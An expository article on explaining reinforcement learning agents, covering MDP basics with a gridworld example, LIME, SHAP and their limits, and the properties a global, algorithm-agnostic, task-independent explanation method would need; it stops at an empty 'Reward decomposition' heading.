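# Global, task-independent explanations of reinforcement learning agents, compared with LIME and SHAP

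## Reinforcement learning agents and what it means to explain one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. After the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a number as its reward. Over many rounds, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more common. Such agents have beaten people at Go and chess, and researchers have tried them on physical systems such as fusion reactors. Most agents now store what they have learned in a neural network, whose weights people cannot understand by reading them.

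Explainable reinforcement learning aims to make these agents understandable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from the field. Some present methods built for agents, and others borrow methods from work on classifiers, notably LIME and SHAP, which explain a model's output by querying the model on altered inputs. LIME and SHAP work on almost any model that turns an input into an output. An agent also turns inputs into outputs, but it does so repeatedly in an environment that its outputs change.

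### The task and its notation

Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states *s*, the situations the agent can be in
- a set of actions *a*
- a transition function p(s′ | s, a), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*
- a reward function, which gives a number for each step
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

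"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A state usually consists of state features, the variables the agent observes, such as position or speed.

In a toy task, a robot moves on a three-by-three grid, with row 1 at the bottom. Its two state features are its column and its row, so (2, 3) is the middle square of the top row. It starts at (1, 1). There is a pit at (2, 1) and a goal at (3, 1). The robot can go up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. Every move earns a reward of −1. Reaching the goal adds 10, and falling into the pit subtracts 10. Either event ends the episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish.

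The policy, written π(a | s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A sensible policy here goes round the pit: up, right, right, down. Suppose that it also moves down from any square in the top row. The return from a given step onward is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 1, the robot's return from the start is −1 − 1 − 1 + 9 = 6. With γ = 0.9, it is about 3.85, because the goal is four moves away and discounting shrinks its reward. All numbers below use γ = 1.

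Two value functions summarise what a policy can expect. V(s) is the expected return from state *s* when the agent follows the policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action *a*, whatever the policy would have done, and follows the policy afterwards. Each follows from the other:

Q(s, a) = expected reward + γ × expected V(s′)

V(s) = the sum over actions of π(a | s) × Q(s, a)

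For the robot they come out as follows.

| Square | Policy's action | V | Q of going right | Q of going down | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), start | up | 6 | −11 | 5 | 1/4 |
| (1, 2) | right | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1/4 |
| (2, 2) | right | 8 | 8 | −11 | 1/4 |
| (3, 2) | down | 9 | 8 | 9 | 1/4 |
| (1, 3) | down | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | down | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | down | 8 | 7 | 8 | 0 |

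The last column gives the occupancy distribution, which is how often an agent that follows the policy is in each state. In a task with episodes, it is the expected number of visits to each state per episode, divided by the total across all states. The robot passes through four squares once each, so each gets a quarter, and the top row gets zero.

This distribution depends on the policy as well as the grid. Suppose a second robot goes up or left with equal probability at the start. Going left bumps it into the wall, so it spends two steps on average at (1, 1) before leaving. That square's share rises from 1/4 to 2/5, the other three squares' shares fall to 1/5 each, and the value of the start drops from 6 to 5.

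### Agents that store values and agents that store a policy

The robot's designer can see the whole table, but a learning agent starts without it and must build up part of it from experience. Which part depends on the algorithm. OpenAI's *Part 2*, a 2018 introduction to the main kinds of algorithm, splits those that learn without a model of their environment into two families.

Value-based agents learn Q. The best-known of them, the Deep Q-Network or DQN, has a neural network that outputs an estimate of Q for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest number. It has no separate policy. Training nudges each estimate towards the reward just received plus the best estimate at the next state:

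Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the size of the nudge. Repeated updates spread the effect of the goal's reward back to earlier moves, one square at a time. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The first time the robot goes down from (3, 2) into the goal, it earns 9 and the estimate for that move rises to 4.5. The next time it goes right from (2, 2), it earns −1 but arrives at (3, 2), where the best estimate is now 4.5, so the estimate for going right from (2, 2) rises to 1.75.

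Policy-gradient agents, including those trained with the common algorithms PPO and A3C, store the policy itself. Their network outputs a probability for each action, and training makes an action more probable when good returns follow it. They usually learn V alongside the policy, to judge whether a return was better than expected. But V gives one number per state and doesn't compare the actions available there. A trained policy-gradient robot might go right from (2, 2) with probability 0.99 while nothing in its network corresponds to the −11 below. Hybrids such as DDPG and SAC learn both a policy and Q.

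Some explanation methods need Q-values. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes one that picks out the important moments in an agent's behaviour by ranking states by the gap between their highest and lowest Q-values. At (2, 2) that gap is 8 − (−11) = 19, and at (3, 2), where no move is disastrous, it is only 2. The ranking is easy to compute for a DQN agent. For a PPO agent, somebody first has to estimate the Q-values by placing the agent in a state, forcing the action, letting the policy run on and averaging the returns. This takes many runs and a simulator that can start from any chosen state. A DQN agent's Q-values are also only estimates of what the best policy would earn, and they may be far off in states the agent seldom visited during training.

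### Where an agent differs from a classifier

Milani and colleagues observe that many methods in effect treat the policy as a classifier, with the state as the input and the action as the label. This describes a single step accurately, since a policy is a function, and any method that can query a function can query a policy. But it omits everything that connects one step to the next. Bekkemoen (2023) argues in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, a review of 189 studies, that these omissions are why the field needs its own methods.

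An agent's actions determine which inputs it gets next. A classifier that mislabels one photograph still receives the same next photograph, and the standard theory of supervised learning assumes this when it treats examples as independent draws from one fixed distribution. The two robots above spend their time differently in the same grid because their policies differ. Any explanation that averages over "typical" inputs must therefore be based on a particular agent's inputs. Querying the policy at (2, 3) gives a definite answer even though the robot never visits that square.

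The effect of an action may also appear many steps later. At the start, going up and going left both earn −1, but one move is worth 6 and the other 5 because of what comes afterwards. In Go, the delay can be a hundred moves or more. The question "why did it go up?" can therefore be answered by the present input (the robot was in row 1) or by the consequences (the way round the pit begins there). A method made for classifiers is built to give only the first kind of answer.

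Reinforcement learning also provides no labelled correct action at each step. An image classifier's developer can compare its outputs with the labels and count the mistakes. The robot's developer has only rewards, which score what the robot did but don't show what it should have done. Sometimes there is no single right action. At (1, 3), for example, going right and going down are both worth 6. The developer therefore can't tell from the action alone whether an odd-looking move is an error, an equally good alternative, or a move that gives up reward now for more later.

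### Kinds of explanation

Researchers have not agreed on how to classify explanations of agents, as Saulières notes, but two distinctions from the wider study of machine learning appear in most of the surveys.

Explanations of agents differ in when they are produced. A policy is interpretable by design if people can read it as it stands. CUSTARD, a method that Topin and colleagues published in 2021, changes the task by adding actions that build a decision tree, such as choosing a state feature to test, so that training produces a tree of simple tests. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training and doesn't change the agent. In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues blurred one patch of a game's screen at a time and measured how much the policy's output changed, which let them map the regions that mattered to the decision. Milani and colleagues warn that people draw very subjective conclusions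 from such maps. The advantage of interpretable design is that the explanation can't disagree with the policy, because they are the same object. But it doesn't help someone who already has a trained network and has to decide what to do with it.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation, like the blurred-screen map, covers one output, such as one action in one state. A global explanation covers the whole policy. The robot's policy can be explained globally in one sentence: it goes up in row 1, down in row 3, and in row 2 goes right until column 3, then down. If training produced these rules directly, they are the policy itself, not a post-hoc explanation. If someone fitted them afterwards to imitate a neural network, they are a post-hoc surrogate, and they explain the network only as well as they imitate it.

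Local explanations don't simply add up to a global one. At (2, 2) the column matters a great deal, because changing it from 2 to 3 changes the action from right to down, but at (2, 3) the column makes no difference. Someone who saw only one of these explanations would misunderstand how the robot uses its column, although each is correct for its own square. Anyone can check every case when there are only two features and seven squares. But Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, study a version of Minesweeper on a four-by-four board, which already has about 175,000 states.

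Saulières also considers explanations of a particular sequence of interactions, which fall between explanations of a single action and explanations of the whole policy. Such an explanation might tell us why a robot took a particular route today. This has no real counterpart for a classifier, because its outputs don't form a sequence of interactions.

### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Beechey and colleagues have in mind the people who develop, test and deploy agents. These people need different things, and Bekkemoen notes more generally that an explanation that helps a researcher may be useless or even unintelligible to an end-user.

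Developers want to find faults, but the return is a poor guide to them, partly because, as Bekkemoen argues, the reward seldom captures everything that matters once a system is in use; some harms are hard to quantify. The dithering robot scores 5 and the other scores 6, which looks like a small loss of efficiency. The score doesn't show that the dithering robot drives into a wall once per episode on average. If it hit a person instead, the risk of injury would matter more than the lost point.

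Whoever approves an agent for use has a harder job, because nobody can audit every situation in advance. They must judge how the agent will act in states that no one has tested. Milani and colleagues say that the difficulty of verifying and predicting agents' behaviour is a frequent obstacle to using them in the real world. A local explanation of one good decision does little to remove that obstacle. Milani and colleagues also caution against explanations that sound plausible but are not based on how the agent decides, because they increase trust without justifying it.

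Beechey and colleagues ask whether an operator who can't understand an agent's decisions should entrust it with a nuclear fusion reactor. While the agent is running, the operator needs to know why it is taking its current action and whether to step in, which is a local question. But to recognise an action as unusual for the agent, the operator must already have some global picture of how it behaves.

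Other reasons to explain an agent are less urgent. A domain expert may hope to learn something new about the problem from an agent that has become good at it, and institutions may need explanations to check for unfair treatment or to hold someone accountable.

Most of these people would be better served by one tool they could use on different agents than by a new method for every algorithm and task. LIME and SHAP gave users of classifiers something close to that, at least for single predictions. Can one method explain a trained agent as a whole, regardless of how the agent was trained or what it does?

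## LIME and SHAP: explaining any model by querying it

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) alter a model's inputs and use its responses to compute an attribution for each feature, a number that measures how much the feature contributed to the output. They don't need access to the model's weights, so the same program can explain a neural network, a collection of decision trees or a model that runs on another company's servers.

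### LIME: a simple model around one prediction

A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one particular input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME on this idea. It fits a small surrogate to the model's behaviour around the input, in five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words. In a photograph they are "super-pixels", patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
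2. Make many altered copies of the input, with a random selection of parts switched off in each. A word disappears from the text, and a super-pixel turns grey.
3. Query the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which parts are on, using only a few of the parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

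In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate *g* that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]²

Here *f* is the model, z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts are on, and *z* is the altered input that this list produces. The loss L measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) makes errors count less the farther *z* is from the original input, where D is that distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. The penalty Ω keeps the explanation short because it is zero if the surrogate uses at most K parts and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the remaining coefficients.

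Suppose an input has two parts, A and B. The model outputs 0.9 when both are on, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.2 with neither. If LIME samples the four versions equally often and gives them weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the best linear fit is about 0.07 + 0.50A + 0.30B. It predicts 0.87 for the original input, while the model outputs 0.9. No linear formula can match all four outputs, because A adds 0.3 on its own but 0.6 when B is present.

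The coefficients also depend on σ. With a very small σ, they approach 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the amounts by which the output falls when only that part is removed. The theory behind LIME doesn't determine a correct value for σ, so it is chosen by rules of thumb. *Regional Explanations* (2026) criticises this practice and reports that slightly different values of σ can produce very different coefficients.

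Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on classifiers whose workings they knew. They limited each classifier to ten features per prediction, and LIME recovered more than 90% of the features the classifier used. They also trained a deliberately bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

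LIME can also fail in two ways that its inventors describe. If a model labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone, turning patches grey can't reveal the reason, since the tone doesn't belong to any one patch. And if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will be faithful. The user can at least measure how well the surrogate fits the sampled copies, and distrust the explanation when the fit is poor.

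### SP-LIME: a few examples to represent the model

A sound reason for one prediction doesn't make the whole model sound. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added SP-LIME, short for "submodular pick", which selects a small set of explanations for a person to read. It first explains many inputs and puts the results in a table W, with a row for each input and a column for each part. Each entry is the absolute size of a coefficient. The overall importance of part *j* is

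I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

SP-LIME then looks for a set of inputs, up to a limit the user sets, whose explanations together cover the parts with the greatest total importance. Each part counts only once, even if several of the chosen explanations contain it. Suppose the words "Posting" and "Host" determine how two emails are classified, while "church" and "Re" determine how a third is classified. If the limit is two, SP-LIME picks one of the first two emails and then the third. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so at each step the method adds the input that increases coverage the most. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

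Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose between two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "atheism" and "Christianity". One scored 94.0% on posts from the collection it had learned from, but only 57.3% on separately gathered web pages. It had learned coincidental patterns in the collection, such as the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism group. The other classifier, trained without many of these words, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Comparing only the scores on the posts would therefore have led people to choose the worse classifier. After reading a few explanations, most of the workers chose the better one, though they were not machine-learning experts. They did so more often when SP-LIME picked the examples than when they were picked at random.

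SP-LIME gives a global explanation in a limited sense, because it shows varied cases from which the reader must guess the general rule. It also ignores the sign of a coefficient, so it treats two inputs as redundant if the same word counted for the prediction in one and against it in the other.

### Shapley values: dividing an output among features

SHAP starts from the game theory problem of how to divide a payoff that several players earn together, when each player's contribution depends on who else takes part. Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied it to models by treating the features as players and the model's output as the payoff.

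The method needs a characteristic function v(S), which gives the output when only the features in a set S are known. In the earlier example, v is 0.2 with nothing known, 0.5 with A, 0.3 with B and 0.9 with both. If A becomes known first, it raises the output from 0.2 to 0.5, a contribution of 0.3. If it becomes known after B, it raises the output from 0.3 to 0.9, a contribution of 0.6. Its Shapley value is the average over the two orders, 0.45. B contributes 0.1 when first and 0.4 when second, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.7, the difference between the output with both features known and the output with neither.

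For *d* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds to S. The first is the fraction of all orders in which the members of S, and no other features, come before *i*.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the output with everything known minus the output with nothing known.
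- **Symmetry:** two features that always add the same amount get the same attribution.
- **Nullity:** a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if v is a weighted sum of two other characteristic functions, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

The example shows why only one attribution satisfies these axioms. The value of v starts at 0.2 and increases by 0.3 whenever A is known, by 0.1 whenever B is known, and by another 0.3 only when both are known. Efficiency and nullity assign the first increase to A and the second to B, while symmetry and efficiency split the joint increase equally. By linearity, these parts add up to 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45 for A and 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25 for B. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that the proof for any number of features uses the same decomposition.

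Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus one number for each part that is present. For a given characteristic function, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions that Lundberg and Lee consider desirable for such explanations. One is that the explanation must reproduce the model's output exactly, which LIME's 0.87 does not do.

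### Kernel SHAP

Applying the formula to a real model requires defining v(S), but most models can't run with inputs missing. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the known features. Their software usually approximates this by filling in the missing features from a background dataset, such as a sample of the training data, and averaging the resulting outputs. This shortcut matches the definition only if the features are independent.

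The number of sets is also a problem. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and twenty have more than a million. Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, avoids applying the formula to each feature separately. It treats each subset, or coalition, as a row in a regression, much as LIME treats its altered copies. Ones and zeros show which features are known, and v(S) is the number to predict. The weight of a coalition is

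(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, a coalition of one or three gets a weight of 1/4 and a coalition of two gets 1/8. The weights are therefore highest when almost nothing or almost everything is known, whereas LIME's fall steadily as more parts go missing. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so the regression must match them exactly.

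In the example, those two constraints fix the starting value at 0.2 and the sum of the attributions at 0.7. On their own, the coalitions of one would give 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, which is 0.3 short of the required sum. The best fit adds 0.15 to each, which again gives 0.45 and 0.25. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns the Shapley values when it includes every coalition. With only a sample of coalitions, it estimates them.

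Even an estimate can take a lot of computing, because the model has to run on every background row for every coalition. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), one set of explanations for 9,000 loan applicants with ten features took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. Tree SHAP is faster and computes exact values, but it works only on collections of decision trees because it needs access to the trees themselves.

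### From one prediction to the whole model

The simplest way to make SHAP global is to explain many inputs and average the absolute values of each feature's attributions. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative attributions from cancelling out. If a feature adds 0.4 to one output and subtracts 0.4 from another, its plain average is 0, but its mean absolute value is 0.4. The result shows which features move the outputs most, but not in which direction, under what circumstances, or whether they make the predictions any better.

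Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, addressed the last of these questions with SAGE. It keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the output with the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are:

v(S) = average loss with no features known − average loss with the features in S known

A feature's SAGE value measures how much it contributes to the model's performance. If a model relies on a meaningless customer number, that number may have a large mean absolute SHAP value because it changes the outputs, but a SAGE value near or below zero on new data because it doesn't make them more accurate. A SAGE value equals the average, over the whole dataset, of the Shapley values for the loss on each example. Covert and colleagues estimate this average directly, which is much faster than computing the Shapley values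 for every example first.

SAGE needs the right answer for each example, which an agent's developer usually doesn't have. Mean absolute SHAP values need only inputs and outputs, so they are easier to apply to agents, although someone still has to decide which states to average over.

### What the methods require

LIME and Kernel SHAP require four things:

- **Query access.** The user must be able to run the model on inputs of their choosing, usually thousands of times.
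- **A list of meaningful parts.** These may be columns in a table, words or patches of an image.
- **A reference for missing parts.** This is usually a distribution, such as the training data, but it can be a single substitute such as a grey patch.
- **One number to explain.** For a classifier this is normally the probability of one class, and each further class needs its own explanation.

Nothing on this list concerns the model's internal design or how it learned, which largely explains why the methods spread. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted an explainer that would work on future classifiers and let people compare very different models in the same terms. For tables of data, such as loan or patient records, the other three items are easy to supply. The columns are the parts, the training set is the reference and the predicted probability is the number. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes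 Shapley values as the de facto standard for this kind of data. Speed also helped the methods spread. In 2016, LIME could explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, though an image network took about ten minutes.

The generality is only partial because the user supplies the parts and the reference, and both affect the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used census data in which occupation was a single column. The model turned it into a separate yes-or-no column for each occupation. If those columns had been the parts, occupation would have received 15 attributions instead of one.

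Patel also tested a smaller change, in which he trained a model to predict income, froze it, and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before the model received it. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people. But depending on the bands, 45% to 94% of them had a large change in the SHAP attribution for age while their predicted class stayed the same. Some of this change is legitimate because the model received a different age. The ranking of features by importance changed much less, and the three most important features typically stayed the same.

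The choice of reference data can even reverse an attribution's sign. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that computes x₁ − x₂² for a person whose x₂ is 4. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the reference data, the average of x₂² is 13, and the attribution for x₂ is 13 − 16 = −3. If the range is 2 to 8 instead, the average is 28 and the attribution is +12. In both cases the model and the person are the same, and raising x₂ slightly would lower the output.

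Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they ask researchers to report the assumptions along with the numbers. Sensible assumptions are often obvious for a table of loan records, but someone has to choose them again for a new kind of input. LIME and SHAP are therefore model-agnostic but not fully task-independent.

### Instability

Both methods normally rely on random samples, so two runs on the same prediction can disagree. Hwang and colleagues kept the model and the input fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a new sample of 100 background rows. For a transformer network on a large loan dataset, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs, so a refused applicant might well get a different main reason from a second run. For the same kind of network on two smaller datasets, the top feature stayed the same in 96% to 97%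 of runs. When several features have similar attributions, a small error is enough to change their order.

LIME appears to be even less stable. In Patel's experiment, its attributions were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than Kernel SHAP's. The comparison was uneven, though, because Kernel SHAP evaluated the model on about twelve times as many inputs for each explanation. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) found that LIME's stability depended heavily on the type of classifier it was explaining. SHAP's stability depended less on the classifier type, but SHAP ran out of memory in some settings.

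A larger sample reduces this noise. When SHAP samples orders of features at random, taking four times as many samples halves the typical error. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) also found that the noise was small compared with real differences between models, with a variance of 0.007 between repeated Kernel SHAP runs on one model and 0.145 between models. However, a larger sample doesn't resolve the choice of background data, which slightly changes the quantity SHAP estimates. Hwang and colleagues found that repeated runs agreed better with a condensed background, but the top three features often differed from those found with the full data.

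Disagreement between models is harder to remove. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, retrained models with different random seeds and found unstable importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also proved, with a computer-checked proof, that when features are strongly correlated no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- it is faithful to the model
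- it stays the same after retraining
- it puts every feature in order.

If two features carry nearly the same information, one trained model may rely on the first and another on the second. Faithful feature rankings for the two models must then differ.

Caraker and colleagues say that this is not a criticism of SHAP, which computes the right values for each model. They recommend averaging over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. That suits someone who wants to learn about the data or a training method, but someone who has to approve one particular model needs to know what that model relies on, even if a retrained version relies on something else.

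### Inputs that could never occur

Correlated features cause problems even when there is only one model. LIME and Kernel SHAP estimate a feature's contribution by changing some features and leaving others unchanged. In census data, this can produce a record of a widowed 19-year-old with a doctorate. The training data may include no one like this, so the model's output for that record may be unreliable, but it is still used in the explanation.

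A dishonest developer can exploit this. Patel cites work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that LIME and SHAP can produce harmless-looking explanations of a biased model. The model behaves one way on realistic inputs and another way on the odd ones that the explainers generate.

The obvious fix is to fill in missing features with values that are plausible given the known ones, which is called conditional SHAP. The version that ignores how features are related is called marginal or interventional. However, conditional SHAP can give credit to features the model ignores. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and doesn't use x₂, but x₂ always equals x₁. Knowing either one is enough to predict the output, so conditional SHAP divides the credit equally between them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that only the interventional version guarantees zero credit for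 a feature the model ignores. The choice between versions depends on whether the user wants to know what the model uses or what information its output reflects. The same choice arises with agents, whose state features are often closely linked.

Some critics object to both versions. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that SHAP's definition can give credit to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. The first problem occurs in a model that outputs 1 if A or B is on, and 0 otherwise. Suppose A is on and B is off. A alone guarantees the output, so B is irrelevant in the logical sense. But if each feature is on half the time in the reference data, the Shapley values are 3/8 for A and −1/8 for B.

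The −1/8 is calculated correctly. Before anything is known, the expected output is 0.75, and learning that B is off lowers it to 0.5. Whether B should count depends on whether the question is about expectations or guarantees. The critics now object to the characteristic function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) argues that Shapley values themselves are not at fault and proposes a replacement characteristic function based on logic.

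People disagree about how much this matters in ordinary use. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, an essay from the newsletter Mindful Modeler, argues that different explanation methods usually give a fairly coherent picture of a model. The essay also reports that two ways of plotting a feature's effect mostly looked alike even when features were correlated, although only one is designed for that case. It describes this evidence as anecdotal. Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence if they all query the same unrealistic inputs.

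### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive attribution doesn't always mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and that a zero attribution doesn't always mean that the feature doesn't matter, though people often read attributions this way. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. "Complete" means that the attributions add up to the output minus the average output on the reference data. "Linear" here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

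Suppose, for example, that a loan model uses only income and gives an applicant a score of 0.6. If the average score in the reference data is 0.5, completeness requires income's attribution to be +0.1. If the model's scores then change only for people with very different incomes, so that the average becomes 0.7, the attribution becomes −0.1, even though the scores for the applicant and people with similar incomes are the same. Changing those distant scores can produce any attribution, whether the score near the applicant rises with income, falls or stays flat.

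Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a statement about tests. Suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as "rises with income" and "falls with income", by looking only at the attribution. The test's sensitivity is its worst-case chance of detecting the second kind when it is present, and its specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly ruling it out. For any test,

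specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches this bound, so no test can guarantee better results than guessing. The proof assumes that some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the possible models include enough piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and attributions do reveal a linear model's local behaviour.

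Because a worst-case theorem might have little to do with the models people actually train, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used the methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output on average, and whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular tasks, probably because both the methods and the questions were local. On images, every method was close to guessing.

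The best defense of SHAP is that these tests judge it on something it was not designed to do. Shapley values divide the difference between this output and the average one among the features. They don't predict what would happen if a feature changed. This defends the mathematics, but not the common practice of using SHAP to advise people or to conclude that a model doesn't rely on a feature.

Other research examines when attributions are informative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that whether SHAP values are informative depends on how rich the class of possible models is. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that they are informative if they stay nearly constant throughout a region around the input. But SHAP values can be that stable only if the model is too, and users rarely have a guarantee that it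 is. In one of that paper's examples, the attribution for age was positive for some of the 50 patients most similar to a given patient and negative for others, even among those of about the same age.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest choosing a specific question and querying the model to test it directly. For example, about 20,000 queries could test whether any of ten pixels in an X-ray's watermark affects a diagnosis. If the model's output can't change too abruptly, the test would detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. It requires the same access to the model as LIME and SHAP. However, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, and every new question needs its own test.

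## Global, algorithm-agnostic and task-independent are three separate properties

A method that could explain any trained agent as a whole would have to be global, algorithm-agnostic and task-independent. Researchers don't always keep these properties apart. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, list a technique called reward decomposition among the global methods that work after training. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call the same technique local and say that it becomes part of the agent during training. Such disagreements are easier to settle with definitions that refer only to what a method produces and what it needs:

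- **Global** describes the result. A method is global if its output covers the agent's behaviour in all the states it may meet, or in a stated distribution of them. It is local if its output covers one action in one state.
- **Algorithm-agnostic** describes what the method needs from the agent. A method has this property if it needs only what every policy can supply, which is an action (or a probability for each action) in any state the user chooses, and recordings of the agent at work.
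- **Task-independent** describes what the method needs from the environment and the people who know it. A method has this property if someone can use it in a new environment without redesigning it.

Reward decomposition is local by these definitions, because it explains why an agent prefers one action to another in a particular state.

A method can have any one of these properties without the other two. Saulières describes a 2016 study in which Zahavy and colleagues recorded the activity inside a DQN as it played Atari games, then drew a map that placed states with similar activity close together. The map is global because it covers the agent's play as a whole. It is not algorithm-agnostic, because it shows the inside of one kind of network. It is also not task-independent, because the researchers used hand-made features, such as the player's position, to make sense of the clusters, and a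 different game would need new ones.

Being algorithm-agnostic doesn't make a method global or task-independent either. In 2021, Druce and colleagues altered a state in predefined ways to find a similar one in which the agent would act differently. Checking an altered state takes one query to the agent, so the method works however the agent learned. But each explanation covers only a single decision, and a list of alterations written for one game is useless in another.

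DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, is nearly task-independent. Researchers have used it on an agent that handles power-grid emergencies, and it doesn't have to be rewritten for another task whose features have names. But it isn't global, because it explains one action at a time, and it isn't algorithm-agnostic, because it can't run on a policy stored as a decision tree.

### What existing methods need

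Most published methods lack at least one of the three properties. HIGHLIGHTS shows people selected important moments from an agent's episodes, and an abstract policy graph diagrams how the agent moves between groups of similar states. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) graphs which quantities in a task influence which others while the agent acts. *SYMBXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) translates the behaviour of agents that run mobile networks into logical statements. The table compares these methods with reward decomposition, Kernel SHAP and saliency maps, which mark the important regions of an image, such as those Greydanus and colleagues made by blurring parts of the screen.

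| Method | What it explains | Needs from the agent | Needs from the task or its designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image saliency maps | One action | Queries or access to the network, depending on the version | Observations that are images |
| Reward decomposition | One action compared with another | A separate Q for each part of the reward | A reward designed in named parts |
| HIGHLIGHTS | The policy | Q-values | Episodes that people can follow by watching |
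| Abstract policy graphs | The policy | A value function | Recorded transitions and readable state features |
| CausalXRL | The policy, or one situation | Recorded episodes | Variables chosen by experts |
| SymbXRL | The policy | Recorded states and actions | A vocabulary of symbols |
| Kernel SHAP on a policy | One action, or the policy if someone combines many states | Queries | Named features and sample states |

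Even methods that look easy to transfer may need adjusting. Septon and colleagues ranked states for HIGHLIGHTS by the gap between the best and worst Q-values in a driving task, but by the gap between the best and second-best in Pac-Man.

Much research explains whole policies, but the field lacks methods general enough to reuse on other agents and tasks. Saulières counts 176 works that explain a policy, 90 that explain single actions and 13 that explain particular sequences of interactions, with some works counted more than once. Of the 176, 54 train a policy that people can read from the start, and another 33 use an environment that is readable by design. About half therefore offer little to someone who already has a trained network. Much of the rest has requirements like those in the table.

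### Reward decomposition

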